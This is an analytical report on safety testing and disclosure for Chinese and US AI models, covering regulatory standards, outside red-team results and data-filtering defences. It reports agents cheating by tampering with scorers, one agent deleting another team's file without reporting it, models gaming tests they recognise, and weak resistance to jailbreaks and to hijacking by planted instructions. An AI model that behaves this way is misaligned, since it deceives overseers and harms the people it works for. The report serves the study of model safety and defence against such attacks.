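These requirements are more specific than those most Western companies publish for themselves, but a model can meet an average pass mark despite a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

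*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains how the process worked under a 2024 draft. Developers could hire an outside agency to run the tests, but according to industry insiders almost all ran their own. They then sent the authorities their question set, blocked keywords and data-labelling rules, and gave them access to the model for separate tests. Provincial regulators often wanted better results than the draft required, and NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to aim for a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%.

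None of this requires a provider to publish results. The final standard calls for providers to tell users about the service's limitations, the models and algorithms behind it, and the personal information it collects, but not about test scores. A Chinese company has therefore probably tested its public chatbot's answers even if it has published nothing about the chatbot.

*Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how closely companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models. The rules apply to services, which the standard defines as providing generated content to the public. A company that only uploads weights for others to run may therefore not have to go through the same process.

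The required tests also provide little information about dangerous capabilities. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. An official technical document from February 2024 included an instruction to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise found that the draft standard issued three months later omitted this instruction. The draft did not require red teaming either, so a model could pass by refusing plain questions even if nobody had measured how much it could help a determined attacker.

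### CAICT's tests of 15 models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, has run tests that come closer to measuring dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released evaluations of nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Z.ai and two models from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

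CAICT was testing how these models write code. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills succeeded in generating complete attack code. Western laboratories try to measure something similar when they ask whether a model would help a novice.

CAICT did not name the models behind most of the results, so the public can't tell which two were high-risk. But only four of the 15 models were rated below medium, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high. The totals don't imply a similar minimum for the other two companies, and either both or neither of DeepSeek's two models could have been high-risk.

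Another anonymous result is even harder to use because the starting rate is missing. CAICT reported that the rate of harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to trick it, which could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

Most of CAICT's regular testing seems to concern content. Its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, says the benchmark CAICT runs with China's AI Industry Alliance covers content safety, data safety and ethics. The report lists tests against capability thresholds separately, and all its examples of those are Western, including the evaluator METR and the Frontier Model Forum.

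For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, with the results to be published afterwards. If registration is voluntary, companies that expect to do badly can stay away, and the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

### What the September 2026 framework adds

The standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The committee prepared it under the guidance of the national internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 2.0 already covered severe risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety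 Governance Framework 2.0* explains that it also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has much more on what models might do without instructions. It covers models that deceive their testers, obtain system permissions without authorisation, hide their real abilities or resist being shut down. It also cites reports of models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. AI agents and robots now have their own sections. Another entry covers an agent that starts a cyberattack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task.

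TC260 sees weaknesses in closed models as well as open ones, because a closed model's safeguards follow rules that the company sets alone and outsiders find hard to check.

These risks are much closer than the standard's 31 risks to what Western dangerous-capability evaluations test. But the framework is guidance, so for now a company that doesn't publish a test for deception isn't breaking a rule. The framework could still influence future approval tests, because regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, in an interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) republished.

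Other recent measures have changed little on this point. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly and that the new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements.

### What the EU and California make public

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the framework must cover how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The law also requires a public report with each new frontier model, in which large developers summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can redact trade secrets and details whose publication would weaken security.

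If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to the authorities within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign agree to write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. The framework defines risk tiers by capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimates when the company's models might reach the next tier. Signatories also agree to report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity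 breach.

Much of this information goes to regulators. Under the code, companies are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Even a company that obeys all these rules can keep much private, including its full test data, filter settings and contracts with evaluators. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose that independent auditors examine confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

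Legal duties also affect what outsiders can infer from a missing document. If a large developer releases a new frontier model in California without a summary of its risk assessments, it has broken the law, the law doesn't apply to that release, or it has no assessment to summarise. In China, the results of the required content tests go to the regulator, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from the lack of a public result about whether a company ran them.

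### Two worked examples

SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers. If every published result reflects a real test, the developers tested at least 31 releases, or 3.6%. They could have tested any number of the other 826 privately, so the count alone is consistent with any true share from 3.6% to 100%.

An assumption about the 826 narrows the range, but the result then depends mostly on that assumption. The total share is 13% if developers privately tested a tenth of them and 52% if they tested half.

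The second example concerns a single model with no published results. Let *p* be the share of all models that developers test, and let *d* be the share of tested models whose results they publish. Untested models never have results. The chance that a model was tested, given that nothing has been published, is then:

P(tested | nothing published) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The fraction is the share of all models that developers test without publishing results, divided by the share of all models that have no published results, whether tested or not.

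If developers test 500 of 1,000 models and publish results for 90% of those they test, 450 models have published results and 550 do not. Of those 550, 50 were tested, so the chance that a model without published results was tested is 50 in 550, or 9%. If developers publish results for only 10% of the models they test, 950 models have no published results. Of those 950, 450 were tested, so the chance is 47%.

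In the first case, the lack of a published result is strong evidence that nobody tested the model. In the second, it is almost no evidence, because it lowers the chance that someone tested the model only from 50% to 47%.

The share of models with published results is *p* times *d*, which is 3.6% for the Chinese releases. This rules out the first case for the group as a whole, since developers who tested half their models and published 90% of the time would have published results for 45% of them. The 3.6% figure fits two other scenarios equally well. If developers tested half their models and published about 7% of the time, a model without published results has a 48% chance of having been tested. If they tested only 4% and published 90% of the time, that chance is less than 1%.

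The formula also treats good and bad results alike, which is generous to the companies. Suppose that half of the 500 tested models do well and half do badly, and that developers publish 90% of the good results and 10% of the bad ones. They would then withhold 25 good results and 225 bad ones, so a withheld result would be nine times as likely to be bad as good. Learning that a company tested a model but published no results should then make an outsider more worried about the model.

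### Language, documents and units

All of this assumes that researchers find the results companies publish. Chinese documents are harder to find for researchers who work mainly in English. China's regulators issued the national standard in April 2025 and put it online at the end of June, but CSET's English translation of the final text is dated 28 May 2026. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a keyword search may not separate reports about safety from reports about ordinary network security. The Future of Life Institute tried to reduce this kind of bias by giving its reviewers an explanation of Chinese rules alongside the evidence.

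Even people who read Chinese can miss published safety tests. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the ChinAI newsletter, follows CAICT's benchmark closely. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he wrote that the benchmark's scope seemed to be shrinking, because an early 2025 update covered only hallucinations (answers that a model makes up). He later corrected himself after finding the evaluations of the 15 coding models in a different CAICT report, where they had been public for months.

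A search limited to model cards and technical reports would miss those evaluations too. Even a researcher who found them couldn't match an anonymous score to a particular release, so a count that requires a match would leave out real tests by an outside body. Conversely, counting every content test as a safety result could make Chinese developers look well prepared for biological or cyber risks that nobody had measured.

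Whether one counts releases or companies matters at least as much. Results have been published for 3.6% of releases, but a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found published risk evaluations from three of 13 Chinese developers, or 23%. CAICT's count is more favourable still, with 18 companies disclosing their practices in July 2025 under the Chinese industry's safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026.

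These figures are compatible because a company needs only one evaluation to count in Concordia AI's survey, and it can describe a practice to CAICT without giving any result. The company figures better indicate how many developers do some safety work, while the release figure is a better guide to what a user can find out about a particular model.

### Disclosure that would narrow the range

The most useful new disclosure would be a short statement, for each release, of whether the developer had tested that version for dangerous capabilities, which capabilities it had tested for, and whether anyone outside the company had taken part. This would reveal no attack methods or trade secrets. If the nine Chinese developers did this for all 857 releases, the range of 3.6% to 100% would narrow to a single number, although that number would depend on the companies reporting accurately.

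An auditor could estimate the true share by picking 100 of the 826 releases without disclosure at random and inspecting the companies' private records. The estimate would usually be accurate to within ten percentage points, which would narrow the range of possible answers from 96 points to about 20. It would make sense to start with each company's most capable models.

Some of the other missing information already exists. CAICT knows which models it rated as high-risk, and the Chinese authorities have test results for public services. Publishing the ratings and results would help users compare products. At least some people close to the Chinese industry support this kind of openness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent, calls for safety evaluations that produce comparable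 and reviewable evidence.

Any such register would have to list content tests separately from tests of dangerous capabilities. If it had a single box marked "tested", the developers of almost every approved chatbot in China could truthfully tick it, and outsiders would still not know whether anyone had checked the model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

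## How the models behave when outsiders test them

Outside tests can supply some of the evidence that developers don't publish. The most detailed public tests of Chinese models' safeguards come from CAISI, an agency within the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China.

### DeepSeek and US models in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

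For the jailbreak test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in the same study, DeepSeek's models provided detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests and the US models complied in 5% to 12%. The two sets of figures don't match exactly, perhaps because they cover different requests or grading methods, but the gap is about the same.

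CAISI also tested agent hijacking by planting malicious instructions in a simulated environment where each model did ordinary work. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on US frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details. CAISI's announcement doesn't include the underlying rates, so the twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%.

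One of the US models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. If CAISI included it in the jailbreak test, at least one open-weight model complied no more than 12% of the time, so open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's results.

DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) evaluated it in April, but published results only on its capabilities and cost. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), researchers at the non-profit laboratory FAR.AI, tested its safeguards. They reported in *Security Stress Test* that their attacks got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in tests covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro is clearly still easy to break, but FAR.AI used different requests and attacks from those in CAISI's earlier tests, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards have got better or worse.

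### GLM-5.2's mixed results

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing any results of its own on safeguards, agent hijacking or cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers these three areas.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking when CAISI tested it in a simulated office, with malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. For each model and situation, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and then measured its success on a separate set of cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

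CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of planting it, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

The results on cyber misuse depended on the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious or unauthorised requests that CAISI wrote, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When jailbreaks did change GLM-5.2's answers, they often made the answers less detailed and so less useful to an attacker.

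In another test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve attacking known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and it refused none of them. With only ten tasks, even a model that refused a quarter of such work would have about a 6% chance of refusing none. But the result shows that training a model to reject openly criminal requests doesn't necessarily make it reject technical work that criminals would also find useful.

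A developer could reasonably allow some of this work, because security specialists also build attacks to prove that a flaw is serious. Z.ai had not published a rule that would let outsiders tell whether GLM-5.2's behaviour was a deliberate choice or a gap in its training.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct. A wrong answer would therefore count against a model, although it might not help an attacker much.

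### Which safeguards were switched on

The US and Chinese models had different protections in these tests. CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, with system-level safeguards on, as they are for the public. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. The Chinese models therefore had only their refusal training, while the US models also had any classifiers their developers had configured.

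This setup compares how much harmful help a person could get from a US model on its public service and from a Chinese model on a private machine. An attacker can choose either one, so the comparison is fair for judging misuse. If anything, it favors the open models, because CAISI didn't test copies whose refusals someone had removed.

The setup doesn't show how well Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot protect their own services. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2, for example, don't show what Z.ai's app would block. CAISI acknowledges that testing those services could produce different results, especially on safeguards. DeepSeek's own ratings of R1 with and without its filter suggest that the difference could be large.

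The setup also doesn't show whether US companies are better at refusal training. A US model might do well because it learned to refuse or because a separate classifier blocked the request. CAISI could have separated these explanations by running the misuse tests on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it used for its capability tests, which had no system-level safeguards. Results from gpt-oss on CAISI's own servers would also have helped, because gpt-oss would then have had the same kind of protection as GLM-5.2.

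### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI carried out its next assessment with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build software attacks or carry out offensive cyber operations.

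The institutes reported no refusal rate. They also ran the closed US models with system-level safeguards turned off to measure the most each model could do. The assessment therefore compares the cyber capabilities of the countries' models but not their safeguards.

The capability results indicate how much the missing refusals matter. In one test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the most capable US models reached 28.5.

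The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks without further human help once someone gave it initial access. K3 did worse against the browser software in ExploitBench, where it gained the ability to run its own code on the target in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading models. A criminal would probably find K3 more useful against a neglected office network than against a well-maintained browser.

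The institutes may well have tested K3 on a hosted service, because they published their first results four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. They mention that the details of K3's hosting limited which tests they could run, but they don't identify the host. If it was Moonshot, the finding also applies to any filters the company was using at the time, and this would be a rare public test of a Chinese developer's own service.

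### A US agency testing foreign competitors

CAISI's work has a political purpose as well as a technical one. When it published the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". An article in Just Security cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models to argue that the United States should take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers".

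An agency with this mandate might choose tests that favour American models, and it has less reason to publicise their weaknesses. US models appear in these reports mainly as a standard of comparison. Some of CAISI's benchmarks, including those for hijacking and malicious requests, are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly. There is a legitimate reason for this, because developers could train their models on the questions if they were public.

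The results still deserve to be taken seriously. CAISI published findings favourable to Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower cost than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. It reproduced some of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own benchmark scores to check that it was running their models properly. It also explained which safeguards were on, which is what readers most need to know to avoid overinterpreting the comparison. Anyone can download the same weights and run a similar test.

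Chinese companies' replies could provide another check, but the clearest reply is to findings from a private British firm rather than from CAISI. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, said it had discovered in July that it could get two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. According to the BBC report *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026), Moonshot responded by opening an internal review. The company said it welcomed outside input and was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

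Moonshot's reply was constructive, and the part the BBC reported didn't dispute the findings. However, Mindgard gave no success rate, and it sells security testing, so it benefits from attention to its discoveries. The Next Web reports that Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about a separate evaluation of GLM-5.2.

### SaferAI, FAR.AI and Concordia AI

SaferAI, the non-profit that also rates companies' safety frameworks, ran that separate evaluation. It gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark with it.

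CAISI and SaferAI both found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks designed to measure its cyber skill. It did refuse most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, probably because those stated a harmful purpose, while skill tests usually look more like ordinary technical work. The agreement between the two organisations is better evidence than either result alone, and SaferAI, unlike CAISI, isn't part of a competing government.

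Opus 4.7's behaviour has a drawback, because a security researcher who hasn't gone through one of Anthropic's verification programmes may find GLM-5.2 more useful.

FAR.AI's later test of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a score can depend on the attacker. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Their attack raised the rate to as much as 99.4%. Moonshot has evidently trained K3.1 Pro to refuse, and a test using only direct requests would have made it look almost perfectly safe.

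FAR.AI has found serious weaknesses in closed US models as well. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, run by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, began with a 2025 report that compared 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. Concordia scored the models on dangerous capability and safety in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. A model with weak refusals therefore rates as riskier if it is also more capable in these areas. Concordia found that open-weight and closed models were broadly similar on safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed. Version 2.0 of the platform followed in July 2026.

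Concordia's broad average is compatible with FAR.AI's near-total success against individual models. The average is taken over standard test questions and shows how models respond to typical misuse, whereas a determined attacker looks for the one approach that works.

### Nationality, openness or the individual model?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It complements the jailbreak tests because it measures how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful.

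Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
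|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | US | closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | US | closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | US | closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | US | closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | US | closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | US | closed | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot | US, China | open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
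| Grok 4.7 | xAI | US | closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | US | closed | 62.8% |

A developer's nationality explains these results poorly. US companies developed both the best and the worst model, and the Chinese models in the open-weight group cheated less often than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Openness explains the results somewhat better. All four open-weight models cheated more often than the seven best models, which are all closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, lists Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the developers of open models near the bottom. But the two worst models are closed, and the best open-weight model did slightly better than Gemini 4 Hydrogen. There is also no obvious reason why publishing a model's weights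 would make it cheat more. Openness may matter mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to have worked hardest on this problem, keep their best models closed.

The developer is a better guide to how often a model will cheat, since two companies took the first seven places. But a customer who knows only the developer still knows fairly little, because rates can vary widely within one company. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers 88% of the 62.0-point range across all 20 models. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

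The individual model, including its version, therefore explains the results best. Some of the differences between models may come from their age and price. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Gemini 4, and Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. If developers have only recently learned to reduce cheating, comparing one company's newest model with another's older one will exaggerate the difference between the companies.

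The margins of error are also wide. Gray Swan's range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. But the gap between Google's best and worst results is far too large for these margins to explain.

Z.ai's and Moonshot's models are both Chinese and open-weight, so their scores can't separate the effect of Chinese origin from that of open weights. Nvidia's model, which is American and open-weight, also did badly, which is weak evidence that open weights matter. Testing a closed Chinese flagship such as Qwen4-Max under the same conditions would help more to separate the two.

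Gray Swan's tests of agent hijacking produced a different order. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, as Faisal reports. The weakest was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from an American company, with an attack success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts. Nemotron was also the easiest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November. Participants succeeded in 11.4% of their attempts against it and in 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

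Gray Swan's results on biological weapons also come from jailbreak attacks. A single attempt has a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's 99.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the highest rate FAR.AI achieved with an attack it already knew to be effective.

An attacker who keeps trying can also be likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely works. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts against Gemini 4 Neon and within 24 against Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some approaches never work. Account bans can also stop attackers early on a hosted service. Still, Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological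 misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes an earlier contest, hosted by Gray Swan, that supports the view that the individual model matters most. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Failure rates differed sharply, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was less common. An attacker who breaks the most robust model may therefore gain a way into several others.

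Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia scored poorly, which is some reassurance that the relationship hasn't inflated its score.

A British test is a reason to be cautious about the low cheating rates of Gray Swan's leaders. UK AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cyber tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text by exploiting security flaws. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. These models were older than Gray Swan's leaders, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved since. Cyber tasks may also encourage more cheating than ordinary office work does, because they reward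 a model for finding ways around barriers.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Evaluators therefore have to inspect what the model did, which takes more work than reading its final report.

### Models that recognise a test

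All these scores are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that evaluation awareness had risen quickly in Chinese models. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

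The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. Neo Research's results suggest that gaming tests, a problem US laboratories already had, now affects Chinese ones too, probably because their models have become more capable. The results don't suggest that Chinese models are unusually likely to game tests, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than all three, at nearly 80%.

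A model can also note that a scenario looks fictional and then act as it would have otherwise. The Next Web describes Kimi K2.6's 60% as the share of cases in which the model both recognised a test and changed its behaviour because of it. But to show that awareness changed the behaviour, researchers would have to compare similar cases in which the model did and did not believe the situation was real. Neo warns more cautiously that developers' tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model after release.

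OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results from its own misalignment scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it was also aware of this in many cases where it didn't mention it.

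A model with a low awareness score may therefore still have recognized the test. UK AISI found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell a test from real use when researchers asked them to. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 17% may likewise reflect what it writes down more than what it can detect.

Test awareness could distort comparisons between models. Suppose that two models would each misbehave in 20% of real situations, but never when they recognise a test. If one recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 4% of them, and if the other recognises 17%, it will misbehave in 16.6%. The first would look about four times as safe, although both would misbehave equally often in real use. This is an extreme case, since real models sometimes misbehave even when they recognise a test. But the model that recognises more tests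 could still have an unearned advantage, and on Neo Research's figures that would usually be the American one.

The distortion should be smaller for jailbreak tests. Accurate instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if the model treated the request as a test. The high rates that CAISI found for DeepSeek (94%) and FAR.AI found for Kimi K3.1 Pro (99.4%) are therefore still strong evidence of weak safeguards. Low rates are weaker evidence of strong safeguards, because a model might refuse a test request but answer a more natural version of it. Awareness of being tested could also raise the rates, if a model treats a harmful request as harmless because nobody would act on the answer.

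Results for cheating, blackmail and sabotage are more likely to be distorted when a model recognises the test, because they depend on what the model chooses to do. It might behave better to pass, or cheat more to earn a high score. Gray Swan's figures may therefore be too low for some models and too high for others.

Tests of Kimi K3 face both this problem and the earlier one, that results can depend on where a model runs. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audits AI models, found that K3 recognised its tests almost every time, even when it didn't misbehave. The group's results for misalignment and persuasion changed several-fold between two test configurations, and some of its refusal figures measured the hosting provider's filters as well as the model. A good score for K3 could come from its training, the provider's filters, or its recognising the test. Testers would have to vary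 the host and the realism of the scenario separately to find out which.

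## Safeguards that remain after model weights are released

A hosting provider's filters don't apply to the copies of a model that people run on their own machines. The developer can't monitor how people use those copies, add a classifier to them or recall them, and anyone with some technical skill can undo much of the refusal training.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot withdraw a faulty version as it could with a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging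 Face.

Casper and colleagues report that people have trained versions of thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many people who download an altered text model probably just want fewer refusals, but the developer cannot tell them from criminals.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

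Data filtering should be harder to undo than refusal training, because the model never learns the removed material. In the most detailed public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with public exam questions that experts had designed to be related to the danger but harmless in themselves.

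The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Software then flagged every document in the training set that contained at least two of these terms. In the main phase of training, the researchers removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the final phase, they tried both this strict rule and a gentler one, which kept flagged documents that a small model classified as harmless. The gentler rule cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

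The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the exam, which doesn't show the possible answers together. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this better than any of the alternatives and were more than ten times as resistant as earlier defences.

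The protection also survived further training on harmless text. Companies often train an open model further on their own documents, which can weaken its safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered ones still lacked the hazardous knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative technique that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

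Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on passages from biology papers, then tested the models with and without the passage that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well when they had the passage. An AI agent that can search the web may find information that its developer filtered out, although a person with the same search tool could find it too. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage, but every defence failed when the researchers combined further training with text supplied in the prompt.

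The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and an exam can't show whether a model would help with laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because an attacker who can manage a hundred can usually manage more. They think good training material may be the greater obstacle. The hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, which might stop a lone novice but not a government.

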